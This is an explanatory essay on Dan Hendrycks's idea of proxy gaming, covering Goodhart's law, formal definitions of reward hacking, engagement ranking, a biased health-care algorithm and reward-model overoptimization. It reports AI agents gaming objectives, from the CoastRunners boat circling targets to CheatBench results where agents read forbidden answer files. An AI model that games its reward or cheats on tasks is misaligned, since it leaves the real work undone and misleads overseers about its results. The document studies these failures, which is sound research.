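# Proxy gaming: Dan Hendrycks's account of AI systems that exploit flawed objectives

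## What Hendrycks means by proxy gaming

Proxy gaming occurs when a person, an organization or an AI system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal but fails at the goal itself. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, has used the term in his writing since at least 2021, and he counts proxy gaming among the ways people could lose control of advanced AI. The problem is much older than AI, and the clearest examples don't involve computers.

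In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook dated 2025, Hendrycks describes a case of proxy gaming in a sales office. The managers want their staff to find new customers. This is the intended goal, meaning what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Because calls are easy to count, the managers judge the staff by how many they make. The number of calls is the proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. The staff are the optimizers, a term for any person, organization or program that searches for ways to raise a score. Some of the staff make short, useless calls, and the managers end up rewarding them for a higher count that brings in no new customers.

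*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines a proxy as a goal that is easier to measure and that "seems likely to correlate with the intended goal". In the sales office, the correlation may well be real at first, since people who phone more often do tend to find more customers. In the paper, gaming happens when an AI system reaches the proxy through a loophole and completely fails at the goal. In the textbook, Hendrycks describes proxy gaming more broadly, as the exploitation of "approximation errors in the proxy", with results that range from second-best to harmful, and he applies the term to people as well as machines. This broader description fits the sales office better, because even a careless caller finds an occasional customer.

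Proxies are hard to avoid in machine learning because a system can learn only from a target that someone has turned into numbers, and there is no agreed way to measure justice or a good education. Some gap between proxy and goal is therefore normal, and it is harmless as long as both lead to the same decisions.

### From brittle objectives to rogue AIs

The term has moved around in Hendrycks's work. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, wrote for machine-learning researchers and sorted safety research into four areas. One of these was alignment, the effort to build systems that represent human values and pursue them safely. Within alignment they listed four technical problems:

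- Objectives are difficult to specify. Clicks and watch time are easy to measure, happiness and good judgment are not, and systems will optimize what is measurable.
- Objectives are difficult to optimize, even for a designer who has the right one. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often pull against each other, for instance, so a search that always takes the next small improvement may settle on momentary pleasure.
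- Proxies are brittle: they can break when an optimizer pushes on them or when the world changes.
- Proxies can have unintended consequences, which neither the person who set the proxy nor the system that optimizes it was aiming at.

Proxy gaming falls under the heading of brittleness, along with "value clarification", the work of correcting objectives that turn out to be faulty when new moral questions arise.

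Hendrycks's work has not kept proxy gaming separate from unintended consequences. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues associated gaming with optimizers that work toward subverting a proxy. They classed platforms that addicted users by maximizing clicks under unintended consequences. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave social media recommendation as their first AI example of proxy gaming, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety introduces the term with the same case. The term has widened from attacks on a measure to almost any case in which pursuing the measure fails to achieve the goal. This makes examples easier to find but makes it harder to say what would not count as proxy gaming.

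The stated stakes changed as well. The 2021 paper contained little about threats to humanity as a whole. In comments for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had kept such risks implicit "to prevent needless dismissiveness" among academic readers. In the same comments, he linked each of the paper's problems to existential risk, meaning the risk of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and described the link for proxy gaming only as "Obvious."

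In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed "proxy misspecification" among eight speculative hazards, alongside others such as weaponization and deception. They argued that goal-directed AI systems need measurable objectives, and since nobody has a measure that captures human values in general, the systems will pursue simplified proxies by default. If a sufficiently powerful system then drives a flawed objective to an extreme, the result could be a world that people do not value, or a catastrophe. As evidence, they noted that recommendation systems built on watch time and clicks have led people into conspiracy theories. This shows that organizations do deploy flawed objectives, but the extreme outcome depends on how powerful the system is, and the authors were openly speculating about that step. The newer name, "proxy gaming", shifts the emphasis from the designer's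 mistake to the way an optimizer exploits it.

The term reached a general audience in 2023, when Hendrycks and colleagues divided catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, competitive races, organizational accidents and "rogue AIs", meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests. Proxy gaming is the first mechanism they give for rogue AIs, ahead of goal drift (a change in a system's goals over time), power-seeking and deception. It may come first because they could point to past cases of it, whereas they described their treatment of goal drift as the most speculative part.

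The textbook contains both views. Its opening chapter still lists proxy gaming among the causes of rogue AIs, but its chapter on the safety of single systems moves it from alignment to robustness, the ability to withstand hazards and attacks. Hendrycks (2023) had already done the same in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk from February of that year, where he described alignment as making a model less hazardous in itself and robustness as removing its vulnerabilities. On that division, the fault in proxy gaming lies mainly in the measure, which a system with no bad tendencies of its own could still exploit.

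In the textbook, Hendrycks sorts the faults of proxies into three kinds. A proxy with a structural error leaves out something people value. Limits to supervision arise because evaluators see too little, have too little time or judge wrongly. Lack of adaptivity means the proxy stays fixed while the behavior around it changes.

### The comparison with adversarial examples

The case for robustness goes back to the 2021 paper's comparison with adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as guacamole.

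Hendrycks gives a toy example in which a classifier takes ten numbers, multiplies each by a weight of plus or minus one, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the input belongs to class A. For the original input, the sum is −3 and the probability is 5 percent. An attacker then shifts each number by 0.5 in whichever direction raises the sum. The ten shifts add 5 to the sum, which becomes 2, and the probability rises to 88 percent. In a second classifier with only one input, a shift of the same size moves the probability from 88 percent to 82 percent. Small changes add up, so an attacker can change the output more when a model has many inputs.

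The same weakness matters in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behavior so that it becomes more frequent. Developers often can't write the reward as a formula, so they train a second neural network, a reward model, to score behavior as people would, and use its scores as the reward. Like any model, it makes errors, and it will rate some outputs more highly than people would. Training reinforces these overrated outputs just as it reinforces good ones, so in effect it searches for the reward model's mistakes, although nobody intended an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues made this point when they wrote that a system tasked with maximizing a learned score has an incentive to find and exploit the score's errors. In the talk, Hendrycks called such a system "functionally adversarial" to its proxy.

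Hendrycks sees several differences between proxy gaming and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples mainly target neural networks, whereas a gamed proxy may be something as simple as a count. An attacker crafts an adversarial example to cause a wrong answer, but an optimizer games a proxy only to get a high score and harms the goal as a by-product. Attackers have mostly used gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical search that also trains neural networks, while the optimizer in proxy gaming is usually a person or an AI agent. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued from this comparison that defenses against powerful optimizers cannot assume that only tiny changes to an input are possible, as much research on adversarial examples does.

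The comparison works best for learned proxies. A reward model can be wrong about what people would approve of, and a more robust one would be wrong less often. In the sales office, the call log is accurate, but it counts calls rather than customers. That is a structural error, and protecting the log against crafted inputs would not fix it.

### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

Hendrycks connects proxy gaming with Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and dates to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He quotes a longer version of the law, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." and a shorter, better-known one, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

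The 2021 paper includes part of the long form in its text and gives the short form in the margin without a caveat. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues printed both in full and called the short one overly simplistic, without explaining why. Hendrycks explains in the textbook that the short form makes it sound as if a measure either works as a target or does not, when some proxies withstand pressure much better than others. He uses "optimization pressure" for the total effort an optimizer has put into raising a proxy, which depends on the incentives, the optimizer's ability and how long it has had. A proxy may serve the goal well under light pressure, but as pressure increases, its correlation with the goal can weaken, vanish or even reverse.

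The difference matters for his research program because looking for sturdier measures would be pointless if every measure failed the moment it became a target. The long form's use of "tend to" and "pressure" allows that some measures may be sturdier than others.

### Reward hacking and a formal test

Machine-learning researchers more often use the term "reward hacking", which means getting high reward without doing the intended task. In the talk, Hendrycks treated the two terms as names for one problem, but his own examples do not quite fit this usage. They include students, academics and residents of colonial Hanoi, none of whom has a reward function in the technical sense, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Reward hacking is more accurately the special case of proxy gaming in which the optimizer is a reinforcement-learning system and the proxy is its reward.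 "Specification gaming", another common term, usually means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome. This is close to Hendrycks's idea, but it emphasizes the wording of the task more than a measurement.

Some researchers also distinguish reward gaming, in which a system earns undeserved reward without interfering with the reward process, from reward tampering, in which it corrupts that process, for example by altering a sensor. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider the distinction imprecise because a reward function could in principle also penalize tampering. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper Hendrycks co-wrote on a test of cheating by AI agents, does not distinguish the two firmly either. Its title uses "reward gaming", but it reviews earlier research, including work on manipulated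 reward channels, under the heading "Proxy Gaming".

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. A policy is a rule that determines how a system acts in each situation, and its expected return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Let P(π) be the expected return of policy π according to the proxy and T(π) its expected return according to the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

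P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising expected proxy return can never lower expected true return. Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms and earns a reward for each room it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
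| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

The two safe rows are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never cleans it. If it can clean each room with some probability, neither row is safe. In the first row, for example, if the robot goes from cleaning the attic on 50 percent of days to 60 percent, and the kitchen from 50 percent to 30 percent, the expected proxy reward rises by 0.1 while the expected true reward falls by 0.1.

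The same thing happens in general because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a system takes each action in each situation. A reward function is therefore like a tilted plane over all possible behavior. Unless two planes slope in exactly the same direction, some step leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, a pair of rewards avoids this conflict only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. A constant proxy gives a system nothing to learn from, and a proxy that ranks every policy as the intended goal does is probably about as hard to write down as the goal. Designers want proxies that are simpler than the goal but still informative, and those are hackable. Limiting the system to a finite list of policies helps, because some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, but considering only policies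 that score close to the proxy's maximum does not.

This supports Hendrycks's claim in the textbook that designers cannot "just choose a better proxy". It gives less support to the hope Hendrycks and Mazeika expressed in 2022 that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize. By the strict test, such a model would have to rank all behavior exactly as the true values do.

Skalse and colleagues themselves, however, call this strict test "arguably too strict." A proxy fails if it misranks even one pair of policies, however unlikely training is to reach them. The test also counts mismatches that hardly matter, such as behavior with a low proxy score and enormous real value. A robot rewarded for washing dishes would score poorly if it solved climate change instead, but it will not discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also does not necessarily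 lead to hacking in practice.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, meaning a baseline way of behaving. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the baseline. This definition is closer to the long form of Goodhart's law and to Hendrycks's own descriptions, in which a correlation holds until someone optimizes against it.

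## The examples, and what goes wrong in each

In some of Hendrycks's examples, a measure stopped correlating with the goal once it became a target. In others, an optimizer found a loophole, and in at least one, the measure was wrong from the start and nobody exploited it.

| Case | Intended goal | Proxy | Optimizer | What raised the proxy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Posts that people value | Clicks, replies, watch time | Ranking system; people who post | Provocative posts | Anger; possibly more extreme beliefs |
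| Health-care algorithm | Finding the patients who most need help | Health-care costs | Prediction model | Nothing; the model only predicted costs | Sick Black patients missed out on extra care |
| CoastRunners | Finishing a boat race | Points | Reinforcement-learning agent | Circling three targets | None outside the game |
| Hanoi rats | Fewer rats | Tails handed in | Residents | Cutting the tails off live rats | Wasted money; rats that could still breed |
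| Delhi cobras | Fewer cobras | Dead cobras handed in | Residents | Breeding cobras | Wasted money; more cobras |

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways optimizing a proxy can go wrong, which they called causal, regressional, extremal and adversarial. The table includes an example of each.

### Engagement metrics

Hendrycks's 2021 discussion of clicks and watch time did not depend on anyone finding a loophole. In the 2023 paper, he and his colleagues went further, writing that systems built to maximize time on a platform often select "enraging, exaggerated, and addictive content", and that people sometimes develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs after repeatedly seeing such content. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least on one platform, and much less for the second.

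Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but rated the political ones lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. This suggests that engagement is a passable proxy for what people say they want to see, and that it fails mainly on politics.

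Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. For posts the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.150. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

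Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's heavy weighting of replies leads it to show people posts that conflict with their values. People's likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, but their replies agreed less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement the researchers recorded, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who replies to a post in order to object to it may therefore get more posts of the same kind. If so, the ranking system would be exploiting something very like a loophole, because it would be treating objections as a reason to show more of what people object to. The researchers have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

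Raising engagement by annoying people would also be an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because the proxy was only a sign of it. People respond to posts they value, so engagement is a sign of value. But they also respond to posts that annoy them, so a system can raise engagement without giving them anything they value.

Whether the proxy has failed depends on whose goal it was meant to serve. A company that sells advertising earns money from users' attention regardless of why they give it, so engagement may serve the company well while failing the user. Users also disagree about which feed they want. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44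 percent to 38. The poll can't show whether heavy users like what the algorithm gives them or have grown used to it.

### Do feeds make people more extreme?

The popular version of the second claim is about YouTube, and there the evidence is mostly against it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In three, viewers chose freely among recommended videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Some got an even mix of the two sides, while others got three recommendations out of four from the side of the video they had just watched. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The slanted recommendations changed what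 people watched but did not detectably polarize their attitudes. The experiments can't rule out an effect confined to a few susceptible people, or a slow one, since each session lasted half an hour at most.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2023) compared automated accounts that copied real users' viewing with accounts that followed fixed rules. Relying on the recommender alone led to less partisan viewing on average than the users' own choices did, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. This suggests that much of the demand for such videos comes from the viewers.

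The results were different on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Users had started to follow conservative activists the algorithm had promoted, and they kept following them afterwards. This persistence may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political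 effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in one political direction, which is different from a drift to the extremes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides some support for a drift to the extremes. In the controlled experiment it describes, personalized ranking combined with a reward for engagement increased both polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

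Two other teams changed the ranking on real platforms to test whether this affected hostility between parties. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving these posts down warmed feelings toward the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and moving them up cooled them by 2.48 degrees. Neither change had a measurable effect on engagement. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This counts against the idea that a system has to promote hostility to keep people engaged.

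*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and wellbeing did not change. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These effects are tiny, but they may understate what a platform could achieve, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and mostly rearranged or replaced items that the platforms had already selected.

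All of these experiments also miss a possible effect of ranking on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement teaches people which posts will spread, and so gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds leaves those incentives in place. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to test without changing a whole platform. If it is right, the people who post are optimizing the proxy too, along with the ranking system. So far, the evidence supports Hendrycks on provocative political content on X, but it doesn't establish that recommendation systems radicalize large numbers of people.

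### The health-care algorithm

The 2023 paper's second AI example is commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

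The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, they had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

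It is hard to find any gaming here. The model did not act on the world and could not raise anybody's costs, and the patients weren't trying to look expensive. The model gave the developers the spending forecast they asked for, and it was fairly accurate.

The case comes closest to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which choosing the highest scorers on a proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. Here, access to care separated them, because patients ranked high partly for being ill and partly because the health system spent money on people like them. The fit is imperfect, since the usual example of this form is random error, and this error consistently disadvantaged one group.

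The racial gap in spending was already in the records before the software ranked anybody, so the harm could occur without any relationship collapsing. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless explain the case using the long form of Goodhart's law, as a link between costs and poor health that tends to collapse under pressure. When Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the disparity, measured in excess chronic conditions among Black patients, fell by 84 percent.

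### The boat race

The boat-racing game CoastRunners provides a clear example of an AI system exploiting its objective. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the game, with the game's score as the reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but did not directly reward progress toward the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its loops so that the targets had reappeared each time it came around. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

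This is what Manheim and Garrabrant called the extremal form, in which a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of behavior but not at the extremes. People who play the game normally collect points as they move around the course, so their scores give some indication of how well they race. In training, the agent found a way of playing well outside that range, where points were unrelated to progress. The case also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy if ordinary human play is the baseline, because the agent earned more points than people did but was worse at racing.

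The score also had a structural error, since nobody had included finishing the race in it. Unlike the error in the hospital software, this one did little damage until an optimizer was used to maximize the score. The case involves one agent in one video game, so it shows that such exploitation happens but not how often. Training rewarded circling, so the agent did it more often, without needing to understand that people wanted it to race.

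### Cobras and rats

Of the two similar stories about pests, the Hanoi one has much better support, because the historian Michael Vann reconstructed it from French colonial archives. In 1902, amid fears of plague, the authorities offered the public a small payment for each rat tail. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, and health inspectors found people raising rats for the bounty. People's motives are less certain, because the surviving account comes largely from colonial officials, who had their own views of the residents. The 2023 paper is suitably careful, saying only that people spared the rats "perhaps to increase the future supply" of tails.

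The cobra story is less well documented than the rat story. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a governor of Delhi offered bounties for dead cobras and citizens began to breed them, but they marked their doubt with the phrase "as the story goes". The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, but the usual tellings cite no document from colonial Delhi. It is best to use the cobras only as an illustration and to base any factual claim on the rats.

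Both stories illustrate the adversarial form, in which people with their own aims raise the proxy because someone has attached a reward to it. The residents wanted money, and they presumably knew that the officials wanted fewer rats. The same is true of students who take easy courses to raise their grade averages, another of the 2021 examples, and of people who post provocations because they spread widely. All of these people can anticipate how the measure works and adapt when it changes, unlike a boat agent that has merely stumbled into a high-scoring loop.

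### A general theory of proxy failure

A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety presented a theory, published by Yohan John and colleagues in 2023, that one mechanism is behind all these examples. In the theory, a regulator has a goal but uses a proxy to judge the agents it rewards or selects. Proxy failure requires both selection, meaning that the agents' success depends on the proxy, and complexity, meaning that the agents have enough possible actions for some of them to raise the proxy independently of the goal.

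Actions can then serve the goal alone, the proxy alone, or both. Those that serve only the proxy tend to be cheaper, so agents drift toward them, and the more complex the system, the more such actions there are to find. In Hanoi, cutting off a tail was cheaper than killing a rat, since a live rat could produce more rats. The newsletter's own examples range more widely:

- Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing the same key.
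- Dopamine signals in the brain help to mark which actions are good for survival and reproduction, but some addictive drugs release dopamine directly.
- Peahens judge a peacock's health by his tail, and peacocks have evolved ever larger tails at the expense of their own fitness.

The peacock example shows that selection alone can push a proxy away from its goal, since no peacock intends to deceive anyone. This is also the best way to understand the boat agent.

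But the newsletter goes too far when it describes complete divergence between proxy and goal as the default outcome. Engagement ranking has been under heavy commercial pressure for years, and the users in Milli and colleagues' audit still slightly preferred its choices overall. The theory also does not cover the health-care algorithm. The hospital selected patients by predicted cost, but patients did not respond by becoming more expensive, so there was no drift toward easy ways of raising the score.

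### One name for different faults

The cases differ in whether the fault would remain if optimization stopped. Health-care costs would still understate the needs of Black patients. In the boat race, though, an ordinary player's points would again be a fair guide to progress, and in Hanoi a tail would again usually mean a dead rat. Feeds fall in between, because a reply was always an ambiguous sign of interest, but the ambiguity did little harm until ranking systems gave replies a large weight.

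Using a single name for these failures is useful to someone choosing a measure, because every one of them began with a stand-in that looked reasonable. It is less useful for counting evidence. The 2023 paper lists the hospital software among cases in which AI systems exploit their objectives, which makes the record of such exploitation look longer than it is. The software shows that people can give a machine the wrong target, which is a serious problem, but it is not evidence about whether machines search for loopholes.

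The name can also lead people to the wrong fix. Better measurement largely solves the problem of a bad measure like health-care cost. But if a measure is being exploited, correcting it may only shift the search to a different exploit. If the officials in Hanoi had demanded whole rats instead of tails, nobody could have sold a tail and kept the rat alive, but residents could still have bred rats for the bounty.

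## Does gaming grow with capability?

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that AI systems will get better at gaming proxies as they become more intelligent, because they will find unanticipated ways to score highly. As a claim about ability, this is close to true by definition. But a small calculation shows that more capable systems could game their proxies either more or less often.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours and does whatever earns the highest proxy score. Honest work earns one proxy point an hour and produces one unit of real value an hour. A loophole takes k hours to find and then earns three proxy points an hour, but produces nothing of value. Honest work earns 10 points in total, and gaming earns 3 × (10 − k).

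An agent that needs 8 hours to find the loophole would earn only 6 points from it, compared with 10 for honest work, so it works honestly. An agent that needs 4 hours would earn 18, so it games the proxy, and the real value falls from 10 to 0. The switch comes when the search takes 6.67 hours, where both strategies earn 10 points. Until then, a faster search doesn't change the agent's behavior, so nobody watching its output would see the switch coming.

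But greater skill may also improve honest work. If the agent that finds the loophole in 4 hours also works twice as fast, honest work again earns more than gaming, 20 points to 18. The agent would then have to find the loophole in less than 3.33 hours for gaming to earn more. Whether gaming grows with capability therefore depends on whether skill at finding loopholes grows faster than skill at the task.

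### Larger agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the claim in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to Covid, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a "true" reward that stood for the intended goal. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

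In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. In one traffic case, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer.

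In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where the agents gamed the proxy. A designer who checked the correlation in advance would have been reassured.

Two of the five drops are weaker evidence than the traffic cases. In the Covid simulation, the proxy ignored the political unpopularity of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell only because the researchers counted early restrictions as unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which many patients would consider a success even though the insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

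Riverraid is a counterexample. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both rewards. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

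The study shows that more capable agents can earn less of the true reward, and that the change can come without warning. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose proxies they knew were flawed.

### How much optimization a proxy can bear

Developers often train language models against a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, then trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies.

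They then optimized language models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To track the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score R under best-of-n sampling followed the curve

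R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the model is worse than if nobody had optimized it at all. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could bear more optimization before the gold score fell.

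The result most relevant to Hendrycks's claim came when Gao and colleagues varied the size of the language model instead of the proxy. Too much optimization lowered the gold scores of both the 1.2-billion-parameter model and the 6-billion-parameter one, but the scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same too. The researchers had expected the larger model to over-optimize faster. However, they compared only two sizes, and they warned that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its proxy actively, as future systems might.

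More recent work has measured how much human feedback it takes to keep a proxy useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it only doubles the amount of optimization worth doing, and it raises the best achievable gain by about 41 percent. Doubling the worthwhile amount again would take a trillion comparisons. If developers use their growing resources to optimize harder, the supply of human judgments is unlikely to keep up.

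### CheatBench

These experiments used systems far weaker than today's agents, which can search a computer for files and run programs. In September 2026, Phan and colleagues published CheatBench to measure how often such agents cheat. Each test includes an assignment meant to be done honestly, a clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a definition of what counts as cheating. In one test, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file that contains the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

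The benchmark covers ten categories, including mathematics, software engineering, protein design and board games. Overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to 77.9 percent, for xAI's Grok 4.7. The rates also varied widely by category. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cheated in 95 percent of the mathematics episodes but in none of the software engineering tasks.

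Phan and colleagues also compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with newer ones on four kinds of task. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. Finding fewer clues looks like a difference in ability, as Hendrycks's claim would predict, but acting on fewer of them has more to do with inclination.

The pattern is less regular in individual tasks. GPT-5 cheated in 5 percent of protein-design episodes and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 70 percent, but in creative writing GPT-5 cheated in 95 percent and Astra in 35 percent. The trend doesn't hold for the newest models either. Claude Opus 5's cheating rate averaged 48.8 percent across the nine categories other than sycophancy (shifting an answer toward the user's views), while Claude Opus 5.5's averaged about 11 percent.

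Explicit instructions made a large difference to some agents. The table shows average scores, in percent, for the original prompt and for two versions with a sentence added.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Told to do its own work | 79.6 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Told "Don't cheat!" | 58.9 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 |

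Telling Astra to do its own work did not change how capable it was, so most of its cheating reflected how it treated an unstated expectation. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in contrast, cheated slightly more when given that instruction.

The software that gives a model tools and passes it instructions can matter just as much. Phan and colleagues ran six models both in their makers' own software and in a general-purpose alternative. The cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 went from 41.6 percent to 96.6 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51.7 percent to 49.2 percent. Because a cheating rate depends on the setup as well as the model, it is risky to infer how cheating changes with capability from a handful of models.

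CheatBench measures attempts to break expectations of honest work, not the gap between a proxy and a goal. An attempt can count even if it fails, and reading the first lines of a forbidden file can count even if the agent then admits it and does the work itself. An agent could also avoid every planted file and still satisfy a careless grader with polished but useless work.

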